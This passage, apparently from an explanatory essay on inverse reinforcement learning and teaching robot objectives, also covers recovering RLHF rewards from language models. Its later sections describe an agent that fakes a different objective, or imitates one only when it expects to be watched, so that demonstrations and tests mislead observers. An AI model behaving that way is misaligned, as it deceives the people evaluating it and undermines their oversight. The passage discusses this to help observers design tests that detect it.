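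Smaller planning failures are harder to notice. Suppose a robot's penalty for mud is 5, but its planner never considers detours of more than three actions. The robot will always cross a patch that it should avoid with a four-action detour. After three such crossings, a Boltzmann observer who started with equal confidence in penalties of 1, 3 and 5 gives the true penalty a probability of less than 0.02. The observer mistakes the repeated error for a preference because the softmax rule assumes that errors are random and independent. A lesson could prevent this by covering the planner's limits as well as the robot's trade-offs.

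### Features the observer doesn't know

Huang and colleagues left to future work how a person and a robot could come to agree on which features matter. Without that agreement, the person may attribute the robot's behaviour to the wrong feature.

For example, suppose the delivery robot also avoids doors, because someone might open one. It meets a patch of mud beside a door and takes six extra actions to go around. An observer who doesn't know that the robot avoids doors will think it took the whole detour to avoid the mud, which implies a mud penalty of at least 6. If they infer exactly and have also seen demonstration B, in which the robot crosses mud to save four actions, they will find a contradiction, because B implies a penalty of at most 4. They can then at least tell that something is missing.

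A Boltzmann observer gets no such warning. After seeing only the six-action detour, the observer assigns probabilities of 0.02, 0.15 and 0.83 to penalties of 1, 3 and 5. The observer seems to have learned that the robot's penalty for mud is high, but even a robot with a penalty of 5 would take that detour only 27% of the time. An observer should therefore also check whether the best candidate explains the behaviour well. A single choice with a probability of 27% isn't suspicious, but three such choices in a row have a probability of only 2%.

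This check can reveal that a feature is missing, but not which one. The robot could help by showing the same patch of mud with and without a door beside it.

### Recovering objectives from language models

A robot that plans with an explicit reward function clearly has an objective, but it is less clear that a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, has one. Developers often tune these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Several groups have used IRL to recover the reward from the responses. In these studies, one machine observes the behaviour of another that is not trying to teach.

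In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tuned two small models to produce less toxic text. They paired non-toxic responses from the tuned models with toxic ones from the originals and looked for a reward that scored the non-toxic ones higher.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used a Bayesian method that keeps a whole distribution over possible rewards. They assumed that a response y₁ from the tuned model beats a response y₂ from the original with probability

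P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αw·(φ(y₁) − φ(y₂)))),

which is the softmax rule for two options. Here φ is a list of numbers that the language model itself uses to represent a text, and α sets how consistent the preference is.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a program to tell the tuned model's response apart from several by the original model. They used the score the program learned to give each response as the recovered reward.

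The three studies measured accuracy in different ways, so their results aren't directly comparable:

| Study | Size of models (parameters) | What counts as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | 70 and 410 million | Classifying a sentence as toxic or not | 84% and 89% |
| Bou and colleagues, toxicity | 1 and 8 billion | Scoring the tuned model's response higher | 75% and 77% |
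| Bou and colleagues, helpfulness | 1 and 8 billion | Scoring the tuned model's response higher | 73% and 73% |
| Beigi and colleagues, five reward models | 7 billion | Agreeing with the known reward about which of two responses is better | 84% to 88% |

Beigi and colleagues' measure is the most relevant, because it compares the recovered reward with the one that trained the model. In Joselowitz and colleagues' study, the recovered rewards classified sentences slightly better than the original reward did, so they can't be exact copies of it. Their method of pairing responses also revealed to the observer that toxicity was the property to look for. Someone examining an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which property to sort the responses by.

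All three groups acknowledge that many rewards fit the same responses. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a candidate reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of these classified text about equally well, but some gave large rewards for harmless text and others large penalties for toxic text. The researchers consider this variety a strength because developers can choose the version that suits them, but it also makes it harder to tell which objective a model actually has. However, the candidates came from a single training run, so some of the differences may only reflect how far the training had progressed.

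Bou and colleagues tried to reduce the ambiguity by adding the evidence in five rounds. The logarithm of the volume of plausible rewards was −196 with one round and −897 with five, while accuracy hardly changed (76% and 75%). It isn't clear how much this narrowing means. If the single round used all the same evidence, exact Bayesian inference would have given the same distribution either way, so the difference would come from the approximation. If it used only a fifth of the evidence, we would expect five times as much to narrow the distribution, even if the true reward was never among the candidates.

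A better test is to train a model on the recovered reward. When Bou and colleagues did this with the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic language by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward. The first reward seemed reasonable for the responses it was fitted to, but it was badly wrong for the responses that training pushed the model towards.

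Beigi and colleagues ran a similar test. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on each recovered reward and had GPT-4 compare its responses with those of the tuned model. The copies won between 46% and 49% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean GPT-4 had no overall preference. However, a method that learned from the same responses without producing a separate reward did slightly better, winning 49.6% of its comparisons with the tuned model, while their method won 48.1%. Reproducing a model's behaviour therefore doesn't prove that someone has found its objective.

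It isn't enough to show that the model has an objective, either. Beigi and colleagues' method rests on the formula

R(x, y) = β log(P_tuned(y | x) / P_original(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt x,

where y is a response and β sets how close the tuned model stays to the original. The formula gives a reward for almost any two models. If someone trained a model only to copy a collection of letters, the formula would still give a reward, which would be high for whatever the letters had made more likely. In all three studies, the researchers knew that a reward had shaped the tuned model because they had trained it that way themselves. For other models, a recovered reward is a useful summary if it predicts behaviour in new situations, whether or not the model represents anything like it internally.

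Teaching people about such a model would be harder still. SCOT, the greedy teaching algorithm, and methods like it start from the true reward weights, which a language model doesn't list anywhere. The teacher would have to start from a recovered reward instead, and would pass its errors on to the observer. The reward would also need features that people understand. Beigi and colleagues took a step towards this by splitting their recovered rewards into features and labelling them. In a model that had learned to write needlessly long responses, they found 22 features that encouraged this, including ones for repetition and unnecessary caveats. But finding such features requires roughly 100 to 500 known examples of the bad behaviour, so the method may miss problems that nobody has anticipated.

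### Honest examples that mislead

Suppose a company is trying to sell the delivery robot, whose penalty for mud is 3, to a hospital that wants its floors as clean as possible. The company shows the hospital ten clips in which the robot takes a two-action detour around mud. Every clip is genuine, and the robot acts optimally in each.

However the company selects these clips, they can't make an exact observer reject the robot's true objective, because the behaviour they show is always optimal under it. This assumes that the observer knows the features and what each action does, and that its initial candidates include the true objective. But the company can leave many false candidates in place. Ten detours rule out no more candidates than one does, so the penalty could still be 2 or 2,000.

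A Boltzmann observer has no such protection. After the first detour, they already consider a penalty of 5 more likely than the true one, and each further detour multiplies the odds of the true penalty against the exaggerated one by 0.77. The company could also give a different customer, who wants fast deliveries and doesn't care about mud, the opposite impression of the same robot:

| Ten honest clips | c = 1 | c = 3 (true) | c = 5 |
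|---|---|---|---|
| Two-action detours | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Crossings that save four actions | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The false impression is also hard to correct. If the hospital then sees the robot cross mud to save four actions, the probability it assigns to the true penalty rises only from 0.07 to 0.16, whereas an exact observer would immediately rule out a penalty of 5.

The Boltzmann observer goes wrong by counting the ten clips as ten independent choices. A robot that plans the same way every time has made one choice, which the company has shown ten times. An observer who counts the clips as one avoids most of the error but still overshoots the truth slightly. Clips that covered both a crossing and a detour would help more, but the company has no reason to show both. Milli and Dragan's theorem about literal and pragmatic observers doesn't apply, because the company and the hospital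 want different outcomes.

An agent that can choose its behaviour, and not only which clips to show, can also act as if it had a different objective. For instance, the delivery robot can take the four-action detour, which makes an exact observer rule out its true penalty. The robot loses one point by doing this, but an agent will accept such a loss if it gains enough from being misjudged. Brown and Niekum note that research on optimal teaching could help people design harmful demonstrations as well as defend against them, since the same calculations show which examples influence a learner most.

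An agent sacrifices more of its own objective as it imitates another in more situations. If it did so everywhere, an observer who believed the false objective would still always predict its behaviour correctly. The danger comes from an agent that imitates the other objective only when it expects to be watched. The observer then doesn't know that the agent's behaviour depends on being watched, and no demonstration the agent arranges will reveal this.

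### Letting the observer choose

The hospital could protect itself by choosing the situations. Suppose it thinks the penalty could be any odd number from 1 to 63, 32 candidates in all. It first asks to see what the robot does at a patch of mud that takes 32 extra actions to avoid. If the robot crosses, the penalty is below 32, and if it goes around, the penalty is above 32. Either way, 16 candidates remain, and four more such tests leave only one. The company's ten clips would have ruled out only a penalty of 1.

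Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved how much an algorithm can learn about an agent's reward function by choosing the environments in which it watches the agent. If the algorithm can change what the actions do in any way, it can recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible, and the number of experiments grows only logarithmically. If it has to choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy, up to logarithmic factors. The second case is like that of a hospital that can decide where to put the mud but can't rearrange its corridors at will.

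The observer also needs to test what they have learned on situations outside the lesson. The hospital could pick situations at random from the robot's normal work, write down what it expects the robot to do, and then watch. If the hospital's predictions are wrong in 10% of situations, it has only a 4% chance of getting 30 in a row right. To detect an error rate of 1% about as reliably, it would need around 300 tests.

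Random tests rarely include unusual situations, so the hospital should add some in which it particularly wants to predict the robot's behaviour, such as when a patient is lying in the corridor. The tests should also look like ordinary work, because a robot that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently the rest of the time.
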